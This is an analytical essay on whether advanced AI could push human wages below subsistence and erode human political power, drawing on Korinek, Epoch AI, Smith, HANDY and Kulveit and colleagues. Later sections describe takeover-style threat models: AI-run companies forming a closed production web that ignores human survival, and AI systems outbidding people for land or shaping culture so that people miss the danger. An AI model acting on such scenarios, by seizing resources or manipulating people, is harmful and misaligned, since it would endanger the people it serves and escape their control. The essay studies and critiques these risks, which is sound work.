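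*P*<sub>h</sub> × *s*<sub>m</sub> / *P*<sub>m</sub>.

If a machine does the work of ten people and costs as much to keep as two, the human wage falls to a fifth of what a person needs to live. Wages would stay above subsistence if the same machine cost as much to keep as twenty people. Technological progress tends to improve machines more than people. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the human body has hardly changed, while the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

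Whether people suffer depends on who owns the land. If people own all the land and the machines, they collect the rents and pay only for the machines' upkeep. Sufficiently productive machines then let the land support more people than it could without them, even though human labour earns very little. If AI systems can own property and machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and the human population eventually fall to zero, unless AI systems either have no use for the resources that human goods require or need something that only people can make.

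Korinek argues that companies could keep growing even if people had no money, because an economy of machines can produce goods entirely for machines. Some readers object that companies need human customers, but a chip factory could sell to a data centre that designs power stations, which supply the chip factory with electricity.

In Korinek and Stiglitz's scenario, AI at first mostly needs things that people don't, such as silicon. Humanity as a whole benefits from the extra output, but incomes already fall for people without the skills that an AI-dominated economy needs. As AI systems multiply, they compete with people for land and energy, and the prices of both rise beyond what most people can pay. The population could then shrink without a famine, because couples have fewer children when they can't afford space and education for them. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that the scenario requires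 some "suspension of disbelief".

The race for land could happen even if AI systems owned nothing. A few human owners who reinvested nearly all their income in more machines would create much the same demand for land, and people who couldn't pay the higher rents would be just as badly off.

In 2018 Korinek saw possible early signs in rising land prices in Silicon Valley, high pay for programmers and a falling labour share. These are weak evidence, because strict planning rules would also make land in Silicon Valley expensive, and programmers are human workers, so their high pay doesn't show that human labour was losing value.

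### Epoch AI's forecast

The best-known forecast of wages this low is in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a 2025 essay from the research institute Epoch AI. Its author guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance that they will be below it within 100.

For the near term, the author describes a race like Korinek and Suh's between machine workers and ordinary capital, in which wages fall if the machine workers multiply much faster. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project slowed by permits. But AI could also help people build railways and invent better machines, and the author thinks wages might hold up or rise for many years.

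The long-term argument is that invention must eventually run out. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention has nearly stopped, nothing offsets the shortage of land and energy, and wages fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

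The author doesn't calculate the two probabilities from a model, and the arguments support them unevenly. Limits to invention can't explain a crash by 2045, since the author believes those limits are still far away. The one in three chance therefore rests mainly on ordinary capital failing to keep up. Even the estimate for 100 years seems to assume that AI will make invention much faster, because a century of growth at 1 per cent multiplies productivity by only 2.7.

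The essay assumes more than it needs to, because the wage measured in land falls as the number of workers grows, no matter how long general progress continues. People who need a certain amount of land to live could become unable to afford it even while new inventions were still appearing every day.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living wage, just as it didn't protect horses when engines replaced them. It means only that people do better by trading than by working alone. A person without land or tools would produce almost nothing alone, so even a wage of a penny an hour would be a gain.

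Few people would work for a penny an hour. Korinek and Stiglitz expect such low wages to cause unemployment, because workers who can't afford to eat properly can't do their jobs. Official statistics might therefore show millions of people out of work but fairly normal average pay among those who still had jobs.

Noah Smith makes the case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay he reposted on Noahpinion in 2026. He imagines an amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is a much better doctor, but using it for the appointment means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes more sense to leave the appointment to the human.

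This argument depends on computing power staying expensive. In Smith's example, replacing the doctor's work would take a fifth of that computing power. That fifth could earn $400 in engineering, so nobody would use it to replace work worth $200. But the high value of computing power gives companies a strong incentive to make more of it. If they could eventually supply the full amount for $50, replacing the doctor would cost $10, and no employer would pay her more than $10 an hour.

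Smith responds that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants to do more with AI, so he expects the value of computing power in its best uses to keep rising. But demand can keep the price high only if supply doesn't catch up. He thinks it may not, because chips are very hard to make and the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* adds that the components on chips are approaching the size of atoms, which leaves room for only about a 140-fold improvement in density.

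These limits could delay a fall in wages, but they look temporary. The figure of 140 compares lengths, so shrinking components that much in both of a chip's dimensions would fit almost 20,000 times as many in the same area. Even if components can't get any smaller, companies can build more factories.

Smith himself names the main exception. People don't compete with AI for chips, but they do compete with it for energy. If energy is what limits AI, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel or food. Smith gives two similar examples. Farms take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

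In his 2026 preface, Smith writes that the real danger is AI taking the land and energy that people need, and he supports some legal limit on data centres. This brings his view close to that of the Epoch AI essay, which also argues that wages depend on whether AI runs short of something that people need too. Smith is more confident that chips will be the bottleneck, and that governments would step in if they weren't.

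### Is there enough land and energy?

People use very little of the energy that reaches the Earth. The planet intercepts about 174,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight, and people use about 20 TW of energy in total. That is roughly 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the figure Korinek and Stiglitz give. Food accounts for even less, about 0.8 TW for eight billion people whose diets each provide about 100 watts.

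Growing food takes a lot of land because plants capture sunlight very inefficiently. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar farms in sunny places produce roughly 10 watts per square metre on average, allowing for nights and the gaps between panels. At that rate, 0.2 hectares could supply about 20 kilowatts, enough to run a dozen or more of Nvidia's H100 chips with their servers and cooling. If those chips could do more than one person's work, the land would support more labour as a solar farm than as cropland.

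AI developers could easily outbid farmers for farmland. At this rate, a megawatt of computing needs about 10 hectares of solar panels. Patel (2026) reports a more optimistic estimate of 10 acres, or 4 hectares, in *The desert may be worth more than farmland once you price compute*. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the computing equipment for a megawatt costs about $40 million. Ten hectares of farmland at $20,000 per hectare would add $200,000, or 0.5%. Even a tenfold rise in land prices would barely affect the decision to build.

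For now, AI needs too little land for this to matter. Solar farms for all the world's data centres would cover about 5,500 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. Solar panels also work best in deserts, where few crops grow. Covering the Sahara with them would provide about 90 TW, more than four times what people use today. AI would therefore have little use for the land that feeds people, which is close to one of Korinek's exceptions.

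Rapid growth could end this comfortable situation within a lifetime. If data centres kept increasing their electricity use by 17 per cent a year, as they did in 2025, they would need the whole Sahara after about 47 years and all the land on Earth 18 years later. Growth would slow long before then, but the calculation illustrates how quickly data centres could go from needing a tiny share of the world's land to needing a very large one.

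The amount of land machine workers would need for solar power depends heavily on their efficiency. If there were a hundred of them for every person alive and each used a kilowatt, solar farms would have to cover more than half the world's land, compared with about 1 per cent if each used 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. But machine workers would also need factories, vehicles and materials. If the world's total energy use rose a hundredfold, it would reach 2,000 TW, more than solar farms covering all the world's land could supply.

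Nuclear fission or fusion would need far less land. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and using another 2,000 TW would warm the planet by roughly 3°C, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. So even with unlimited cheap fuel, the Earth's ability to get rid of heat would be a fixed factor. Solar power causes much less of this warming, since most of the sunlight that hits the panels would have heated the ground anyway.

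Computing in space could avoid both problems. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, and Korinek and Stiglitz accept that AI might overcome one resource limit after another by finding resources further away. But a computer in orbit can only lose heat by radiating it. A radiator at room temperature sheds less than 500 watts per square metre from each side, so a 200-megawatt data centre would need one at least as large as thirty football pitches. The radiator and the solar panels would have to be launched from Earth or built in space.

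People could also live on less land. If factories could turn electricity into food with 10 per cent efficiency, feeding one person would take a kilowatt, or about 100 square metres of solar panels, which is a twentieth of the cropland per person today. In the earlier example, this would cut what the woman pays for the land that feeds her by 95 per cent.

Physical shortages of land or sunlight are therefore very unlikely to push wages below subsistence in the next 20 years. Shortages of power lines and generators could raise prices much sooner, but companies can eventually build more of both. Over a century of very fast growth, shortages of land or sunlight could push wages below subsistence. People's access to farmland would then depend on whether AI's owners found it cheaper to use deserts or orbit instead, and on how much land people still needed.

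### When cheap goods make land more expensive

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson, the technology writer who doubted that today's property laws would survive, objects more simply that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, including food and clothing. This is plausible for clothing, which machines can make in huge quantities. It's less clear for anything that takes up a lot of land, because people may spend what they save on clothes competing for better places to live.

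Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when this happens. People in the model want machine-made goods, land and other ordinary things. They can use the economy's basic resources directly or turn them into machine-made goods. Write *M* for those resources and *E* for the amount that goes into machine-made goods. Total land rent is then

*k* × (*M* − *E*),

where *k* depends on how much people value land compared with ordinary things. Rents rise if automation reduces *E* and fall if it increases *E*. The price of machine-made goods doesn't settle the matter by itself.

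For example, let *M* be 100, *k* be 1 and *E* be 60, which makes total rent 40. Automation then cuts the price of machine-made goods to a tenth. If people buy five times as many, they spend 30 on them and rent rises to 70. If they buy 15 times as many, they spend 90 and rent falls to 10. Rents therefore rise when people soon have all the machine-made goods they want, and fall when they keep finding new ones to buy. In Forethought's example, people who lost interest in buying more of these goods spent the money on human services, but it can also go to landlords.

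In Song's model, the share of land a household gets to use is a weighted average of its share of purchasing power and its share of land ownership. With equal weights, a household with a fifth of the average purchasing power and no land gets to use a tenth of the average amount of land. If it owned an average amount of land, it would get to use 60 per cent of the average.

If the number of chips is fixed but each one keeps getting more productive, the rent on chips can fall almost to zero. It stays high only if something limits the total amount of computing that people can do with them. In Song's simulations, the rent falls from 64 to nearly nothing without such a limit and rises from 446 to 607 with one. Smith's optimism about scarce computing power would therefore last only if something limited total computing without also making food and housing expensive.

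Song used generative AI extensively for the paper, including the algebra, and says the proofs still need a final manual check. The central formula is easy to confirm because it follows directly from the assumption that people divide their remaining spending between land and ordinary things in fixed proportions. A bigger limitation is that, in the model, making goods takes no land. Data centres and solar farms do take land, so in reality rents could rise even when people spend more on machine-made goods.

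### People who don't live on wages

A wage below the cost of living is a disaster only for people who have nothing else to live on. In the example with a hundredfold increase in labour and capital, output is 63 times as high and landowners receive a tenth of it. If everyone owned an equal share of the land, each person would receive more than six times the old average income in rent alone. They would be much better off, even though an hour's work would rent only a hundredth as much land as before.

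The Epoch AI essay is broadly optimistic because people might live comfortably on investments, government benefits or charity even if their labour were worth almost nothing. It also warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and would then have no wages to fall back on.

Tenants without savings would be in danger first. Homeowners would still have to buy food and electricity, while a farmer who owns her fields would have both a home and food. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that people like her would sell, because AI systems could be more patient and earn more from the land. She would be rich for a while, but her children would have to rent or buy at whatever price land had reached by then.

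Government benefits would help only if they kept up with the price of land. Suppose the woman from the earlier example loses her job and receives a benefit of £30,000, equal to her old wage. If the government linked the benefit to average wages, it would still be £30,000 after land became a hundred times as expensive. Her land would cost £150,000 and everything else £28,500, so she would need £178,500 to live as she did before.

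## Models of collapse that combine inequality with overuse of resources

In the wage models, land can become too expensive but never wears out, whereas people who take too much from forests, soils and fish stocks one year leave less for the next. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, built a small model of a society that can both overuse nature and share its wealth unequally. They started from the equations biologists use for predators and prey, with people as the predators and nature as the prey. They added a store of wealth, which lets people keep eating for a while after nature has begun to decline, and an elite that controls that wealth.

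### The four equations

HANDY follows the number of commoners *x*<sub>C</sub>, the number of elites *x*<sub>E</sub>, the amount of nature *y* and the amount of accumulated wealth *w* (which meant the wage in earlier sections). Each year they change as follows:

- commoners: *β*<sub>C</sub>*x*<sub>C</sub> − *α*<sub>C</sub>*x*<sub>C</sub>
- elites: *β*<sub>E</sub>*x*<sub>E</sub> − *α*<sub>E</sub>*x*<sub>E</sub>
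- nature: *γy*(*λ* − *y*) − *δx*<sub>C</sub>*y*
- wealth: *δx*<sub>C</sub>*y* − *C*<sub>C</sub> − *C*<sub>E</sub>

The first two lines are births minus deaths. In the third, nature regrows at a speed that depends on *γ*, fastest when half of its full size *λ* is left. Only commoners work. They turn *δx*<sub>C</sub>*y* of nature into wealth, so *δ* measures how much each worker extracts. The two groups then consume *C*<sub>C</sub> and *C*<sub>E</sub> from the store of wealth. A commoner gets a subsistence salary, and an elite gets *κ* times as much.

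Birth rates are constant, at 3 per cent a year in most runs. Death rates rise from 1 per cent when people have enough to 7 per cent in a total famine. When the store runs low, everyone's consumption falls by the same fraction, and the commoner population stops growing once its consumption reaches two-thirds of subsistence. If *κ* is 100, the elites still have 67 times what they need at that point, and their population keeps growing by 2 per cent a year. They don't fall below subsistence until consumption has dropped to 1 per cent of its normal level.

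### Two ways to collapse

In a society without elites, the outcome depends on how much each worker extracts. At the best rate, natural resources stay at half their maximum and support the largest possible population, 75,000 people with the paper's usual values.

| Extraction per worker | What happens without elites |
|---|---|
| Best rate | The population rises smoothly to its maximum and stays there |
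| 2.5 times the best rate | It overshoots, swings up and down, and settles at a lower level |
| 4 times | It booms and collapses over and over as nature recovers |
| 5.5 times | Nature and the population both collapse for good |

Motesharrei and colleagues call a collapse that begins with the exhaustion of nature "Type-N", and it can happen without any inequality. They also tried adding people to the model who don't work but consume as much as everyone else. Adding them did no harm in itself. In one run, a society with one non-worker for every four workers collapsed completely, but it survived with six non-workers for every worker because fewer people were extracting resources.

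The other kind of collapse, "Type-L", begins with a shortage of labour. Motesharrei and colleagues took the equal society at its best rate of extraction, set *κ* to 100 and added an elite population of 0.001. For about 500 years the result looked the same as it had without elites. The elite population grows at 2 per cent a year, so by then it numbers about 20 and consumes as much as 2,000 commoners. Two hundred years later it numbers about 1,000 and consumes as much as 100,000 commoners, more than nature can support. The commoners starve, nobody is left to produce anything, and the elites starve after them. Nature then grows back to its full size.

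With extraction at 15 times the best rate as well, people and nature both collapse, about 250 years after wealth starts to decline.

Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, proved that these results don't depend on particular parameter values. If elites always get more than commoners, and more food never slows a group's growth, both populations in HANDY eventually die out. They also found that the society can stabilize if enough elites drop into the commoner class. Their historical example is primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits everything and his siblings get nothing. The trusts that Trammell and Patel expect rich families to set up would work against this movement out of the elite by stopping heirs from losing the fortune.

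### What HANDY leaves out

Motesharrei and colleagues describe their runs as "thought experiments" and say the model isn't meant to describe actual cases. They did not fit its parameters to the history of any society, so the 500 years in the Type-L run are not a forecast. The model lumps oil, forests and sunlight together as "nature", assumes that technology has no net effect on how much people extract, and keeps *κ* constant during each run, even in a famine.

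The constant birth rates may be the most serious problem with HANDY. Its populations stop growing only when enough people die, whereas couples in rich countries have chosen to have fewer children. Motesharrei and colleagues present one unequal society that avoids collapse, with *κ* at 10, and conclude that less inequality and slower population growth can prevent disaster. But in that run they raised the commoners' birth rate from 3 to 6.5 per cent. By the paper's formulas, the commoners end up on a twelfth of subsistence pay and die at 6.5 per cent a year, so they live about 15 years on average.

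The paper also uses Easter Island as a historical example of a society exhausting its natural resources, but Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, report that recent research has disproved the story of a population crash there in the 1600s. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024) applies HANDY only to pre-industrial societies, which seems a sensible limit.

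Badoual and colleagues also filled one of the gaps by adding a separate equation for non-renewable resources, in a version of the model without classes. If people consume more than they can extract from renewable sources, a larger stock of oil or ore lets the population grow larger and last longer, and can give the "illusion of a steady state", but the population still collapses. In their runs, permanent damage to nature always led to collapse, but late action often prevented extinction when nature could still recover.

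HANDY became famous before it was published. According to Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2017), in *Population and Climate Change*, a Guardian blog post about it had 40 million hits. Some news reports credited the study to NASA, but in March 2014 the agency said it had not "solicited, directed or reviewed" it. A NASA grant had paid for part of the work, and the researchers had used tools developed for a separate NASA project. The agency's name gave the model undeserved authority, though that doesn't affect whether the equations are right.

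### When machines do the work

The elites in a Type-L collapse die because production, *δx*<sub>C</sub>*y*, is zero when there are no commoners. If the elites owned machines that could do the work of *M* commoners, production would be *δ*(*x*<sub>C</sub> + *M*)*y*, which stays above zero when the commoners are gone.

The table shows where the model ends up if *M* is 75,000, workers and machines extract at the best rate, *κ* is 100 and the machines cost nothing to run. These results are inferred from the equations. Motesharrei and colleagues published no runs with machine labour.

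| Case | Commoners | Elites | Output, compared with the equal society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Machines, elites keep multiplying | 0 | 75,000 | 100% |
| Machines, elites stay at 500 | about 20,000 | 500 | about 93% |

In the second case the commoners disappear and output doesn't fall, but the elites multiply until they are as poor as the commoners used to be. In the third case the elites have fewer children and stay rich, and about a quarter as many commoners survive as in the equal society. Even this depends on HANDY's generous assumption that commoners keep getting paid from the store whether or not anyone needs their work, which owners of machines might not do.

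Akhavan and Yorke come closest to drawing the same conclusion. Their proof assumes that elites depend completely on food that commoners gather. They point out that without this condition, commoners could die out while elites multiplied without limit, for instance if the elites had an unlimited outside source of food. They don't mention machines, but a fully automated farm would be such a source as long as its land and energy lasted.

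The owners would still depend on nature if they had machines. If they doubled *M* to 150,000 at the same rate of extraction, nature and output would both dwindle to nothing, even with no commoners left. How far this applies to AI depends on whether using the resource depletes it. Data centres can drain an aquifer, but solar panels don't reduce the next day's sunshine.

In the HANDY model, elites do damage over centuries as their population grows. Today's rich don't have enough children to strain the world's food supply, so the AI scenario depends instead on growth in the number of their machines.

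In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) argues that people with a tiny share of income might not survive in an astronomically rich economy, where Bostrom suggests even a tiny share would be a fortune. This could happen if most of the growth were in online services while food still depended on scarce resources, because competing uses of those resources would drive up the price of food. Pueyo cites the role of biofuels in recent famines, when fuel for cars competed with food.

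Pueyo doesn't think the owners would be safe either. Companies that keep their earnings grow faster than those that pay them out. If two firms start at the same size and each earn 20 per cent a year, but one gives a quarter of its earnings to shareholders, that firm will be half the size of its rival after about 16 years. Over time, he argues, firms that pay nothing to humans would take over, and people who lived on dividends would be like parasites on the system. But shareholders still own a company that reinvests everything, and they can sell their shares or replace the board. Pueyo's argument works only if the winning firms belong to nobody or to each other, and he deliberately assumes that governments hardly interfere. It is therefore more useful as a warning about ownerless companies than as a prediction of what will happen to the owners of today's companies.

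The rich might also need everyone else as customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines how AI could hurt the owners of capital by shrinking the middle class on which mass consumption depends. Its model assumes increasing returns, so each unit costs less when a firm makes more of them. A phone that costs billions to develop is affordable if a hundred million people buy one, but extremely expensive if only ten thousand do. This gives owners a reason to care about other people's incomes, but a much weaker one than in HANDY, where elites starve without commoners. Owners could accept worse phones or use AI to develop them more cheaply.

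HANDY doesn't model any political response that could change the outcome. It counts riots and revolutions only as extra deaths, so a revolt can't redistribute wealth. A real revolt might, although *When AI Comes for the Elites*, an essay on the collapse researcher Peter Turchin's website, argues that popular anger doesn't bring down governments unless breakaway members of the elite organise it.

### World3 and the bets on scarcity

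HANDY's much larger predecessor is a computer model of the whole world that Jay Forrester built in the early 1970s. It included population, investment, food, resources and pollution. A later version, World3, was the basis of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, which warned that economic growth would end in collapse. Defenders point out that most runs of the model end in collapse under many different assumptions.

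Badoual and colleagues object that World3 has hundreds of variables and thousands of parameters, and that nobody can know them all well enough to make reliable long-term predictions. Researchers have recently refitted the model to newer data, which can improve its match with the past, but data from decades of growth can't show whether the model is right about what happens after a peak. World3 also uses world totals, so it can't represent a rich minority thriving while others starve. HANDY can, but it has hardly been compared with data. Neither model can give a probability for the AI scenario.

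Forecasts that the world would run out of particular resources have a poor record. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of any raw materials Ehrlich chose would not rise faster than inflation. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ten years later the world had about 800 million more people, but all five metals were cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. In 2005 the banker Matthew Simmons bet the journalist John Tierney that oil, then $65 a barrel, would average at least $200 in 2010. Oil reached $145 in 2008, but the 2010 average was $80, or $71 in 2005 money.

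Simon expected to win because when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people then look for more of it, recycle it, use less or find a substitute. Telephone companies, for example, replaced copper wires with glass fibre. He was also lucky with his dates, since metal prices were high in 1980 and Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods. Even so, the two bets are good evidence against assuming that demand from AI will exhaust the world's copper or oil.

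They are much weaker evidence about fixed factors such as land, because high prices can't create more land the way they fund new copper mines. The main remedy left on Simon's list is to use less land, as farmers did by adopting fertiliser and better seeds.

The bets also measured prices in dollars, whereas the AI scenario depends on prices relative to income. Copper that is 20 per cent cheaper is still harder to afford for someone whose income has halved. Simon called human inventiveness the "ultimate resource", and AI could add much more inventiveness. But inventors mostly work on problems that someone will pay them to solve. If AI companies were the highest bidders for land and energy, much of that effort might go into making data centres cheaper to run, and less into feeding people who have no money.

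## How economic loss could become permanent loss of power

People who lose their wages can still vote to tax the owners of machines. Suppose automation doubles American output and eliminates wages. Labour receives 52.8 per cent of national income today, which would be about 26 per cent of the doubled total, so a tax at that rate could replace all the lost pay. The owners would still have about three times their old income.

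Governments have made similar bargains before. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how industrialisation destroyed older ways of living and raised the threat of socialist revolution. Every advanced economy responded by building a welfare state that included pensions, unemployment insurance, and public schools and health care. Even Germany, whose chancellor did not answer to parliament, began paying sickness benefits in 1883, partly to win workers away from the socialists.

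Poverty therefore becomes permanent only if something stops people from voting for a remedy or frightening a government into providing one. Several writers think automation could do this.

### What governments need people for

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens largely because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought this need had made states more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers builds schools, and one that wants a motivated army has reason to extend political rights. Autocrats face the same pressure. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education and the rule of law helped turn dictatorships into democracies within two generations.

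Automation could turn education from a gain for the treasury into a loss. Suppose a country spends £100,000 educating a child, which adds £600,000 to that person's lifetime earnings. At a 30 per cent tax rate, the treasury gets back £180,000. If wages fall to a third of their old level, roughly what happens in Korinek and Suh's collapse scenario, the same education brings in £60,000 in tax and the treasury loses £40,000.

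Most governments are far from this point. In 2022, taxes on company profits made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5 per cent in the United States. Most of the rest came from taxes on what people earned, spent and owned.

Governments also need people to carry out orders. In February 1917 the tsar ordered soldiers in Petrograd to suppress the crowds, but many joined the crowds instead, and the monarchy fell within days. Large projects depend on cooperation too. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Someone with a workforce of AI systems would not have to persuade as many people that a project was acceptable.

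Meanwhile, the owners would have a great deal of money to spend on politics. In the opening example, the tax would cost them about $16 trillion a year. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent roughly $16 billion, a thousandth of that, on the 2024 American federal elections. Campaign money often fails to change votes, but the owners could also pay for lobbyists, news outlets and private security, and the size of the tax would give them reason to keep trying.

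Spending on pensioners is a good reason to doubt that governments only look after people who are useful to them. Most pensioners no longer work and none are likely to become soldiers, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in rich democracies. Pensions have political support because pensioners vote, and because younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. But governments still need those younger people to work and serve as soldiers, and no state has yet had to decide how to treat a population in which hardly anyone's work mattered.

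### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

The closest examples are rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from oil or other resources. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who write about the economics of AI, think advanced AI could put every government in this position. They call this the "intelligence curse". Companies and states that earned their money from AI would have little reason to invest in people, because the investment would no longer bring a return.

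The name comes from the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals end up poorer or less free than others. The statistics behind it are disputed. In 1995 the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries with large resource exports relative to their output had grown more slowly over the previous two decades. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte objected in 2008 that a country can score highly on this measure just because the rest of its economy is weak. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, the one with an output of $20 billion looks ten times as dependent as the one with $200 billion. When Brunnschweiler and Bulte instead measured the value of the resources in the ground, they found that countries with more resources had grown faster.

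Researchers have similarly disagreed about whether resource income harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil made countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and reported in 2011 that growing resource income had not made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments had taken over oil fields from foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends on who collects the income. A government that owned the AI systems would have more power over its citizens than one that had to tax private companies, though those companies might then have more power over the government.

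Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy with generous public services. It already had competitive elections, independent courts and strong trade unions, which suggests that good institutions can survive large resource income if they are in place first. But oil never replaced Norwegian workers. Most work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages, so Norway's experience isn't evidence of what happens when a government no longer needs its people's work.

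Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog point out that both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each spent decades under a single autocrat, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

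Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by how much the rulers feared their own people. Oman's sultan came to power during a Marxist rebellion and had good reason to buy support. The intelligence curse is therefore less automatic than its name implies, because a ruler who doesn't need workers may still share the money. But the comparison is also more worrying, because every oil ruler so far has depended on human guards, and AI-run surveillance and policing could remove the fear that led the sultan to share.

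### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond governments. They say people influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also without trying, because these systems can't run without people. For example, a bakery makes food that humans can eat because humans buy it. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

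Consumers currently account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy. If AI took over most work, companies would increasingly produce for whoever had the money. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment and the worse one absolute disempowerment. These correspond closely to relative marginalisation and absolute deprivation.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two main routes to absolute disempowerment. AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, much as in Korinek and Stiglitz's scenario. If AI could also use these resources more efficiently, there would be constant pressure to move them away from human uses. The researchers don't estimate how much land or energy this would take. A worldwide shortage of land is very unlikely in the next 20 years, based on the earlier calculations.

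The other route doesn't require a shortage. If too few customers could pay, companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on. Suppose a water company spends £10 million a year on its pipes and has 100,000 customers, who pay £100 each. If only 10,000 can still pay, the bill rises to £1,000, and some of them drop out too. Meanwhile, entertainment could be almost free, because it needs little besides cheap computation.

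People would have to notice what was happening and agree on a response, and AI's influence on culture could make both harder. Harmful ideologies have tended to limit their own spread, because communities that adopted them did badly. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, an ideology could keep spreading even if its human followers did badly. AI companions and advisers might also persuade people that nothing was wrong.

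Losses in one area could then cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use some of the profit to shape laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws bring them more profit. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which influenced both laws and public opinion for decades. A government that depended on AI revenue would have less reason to resist this influence.

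In this account, even redistribution makes people more vulnerable if they later lose control of the government. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of on employers. The state no longer needs their taxes, and it can threaten to stop their payments. People are still better off with redistribution than with neither wages nor benefits.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that the links between the economy, the state and culture are neutral, since voters can use the state to restrain companies just as companies can use money to influence the state. Their prediction therefore also depends on the claim that competition pushes everyone to rely more on AI. This is convincing for firms and armies, which can lose to rivals if they fall behind. It is less convincing for courts and parliaments, which don't close when they are slow, although a country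 with slow institutions might lose ground to other countries.

Delay could also make the loss harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will soon do, which would make them easier to replace. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) similarly argues that each new crisis takes money and experts away from governments' long-term work, until nobody is left who could challenge the AI systems' decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures carry little weight because they don't come from measurements of real institutions.

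### The production web

Critch's "production web" is an extreme form of this drift. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that describes two pressures behind it. Companies automate their operations to work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are also faster. Eventually they form a closed economy of machines like the one Korinek describes, and no longer need human workers or customers.

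In Critch's original story, people benefit at first and realise too late that the companies' goals don't include keeping humans alive. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Environmental damage could kill even people who had never been outbid for resources. A landowner can refuse to sell, but nobody owns the atmosphere, and a company that damages it pays nothing unless a government makes it pay. For example, machines running on clean fuel would still give off waste heat, which would warm the planet if they used enough of it.

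Wealth would not protect the owners from unbreathable air, so they would have as much reason as everyone else to stop the companies. This weakens the story if human shareholders can still replace the managers. The owners might fail anyway if each company expected its rivals to carry on, the same expectation that leads fishing fleets to empty a sea they all need. Governments have sometimes solved such problems, as when they agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and later phased most of them out. But those chemicals had substitutes, and their manufacturers had no control over the police or the food supply. In 2024 Critch put the chance of extinction through gradual loss of control at 50 per cent, on top of other risks from AI.

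### Colonised societies as a precedent

Carvalho treats radical concentration as a "tail risk", an outcome that is unlikely but extreme enough that people should consider it. In his scenario, governments want growth and fear foreign rivals, so they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up energy, transport and other industries, forming what he calls an "AI black hole", and become partners of the security services. They could punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which would affect it much as a national strike would. Once the elite no longer needed other people's work, it would have no reason to pay for schools or support a basic income.

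Carvalho also expects people to learn fewer skills when they have to compete with AI, partly because they would have fewer successful people to copy. Human productivity could collapse, and total output could fall instead of booming. A fall in output is hard to reconcile with AI that does every job better than people, but it is more plausible during a transition in which people lose skills before machines have fully acquired them.

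Carvalho considers the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent. Newcomers with better technology took over the economy, and the skills and beliefs that had organised people's lives lost much of their value. He gives the samurai as a milder example. Japan's most skilled swordsmen could not defeat conscripts with rifles, and they soon lost their place in society.

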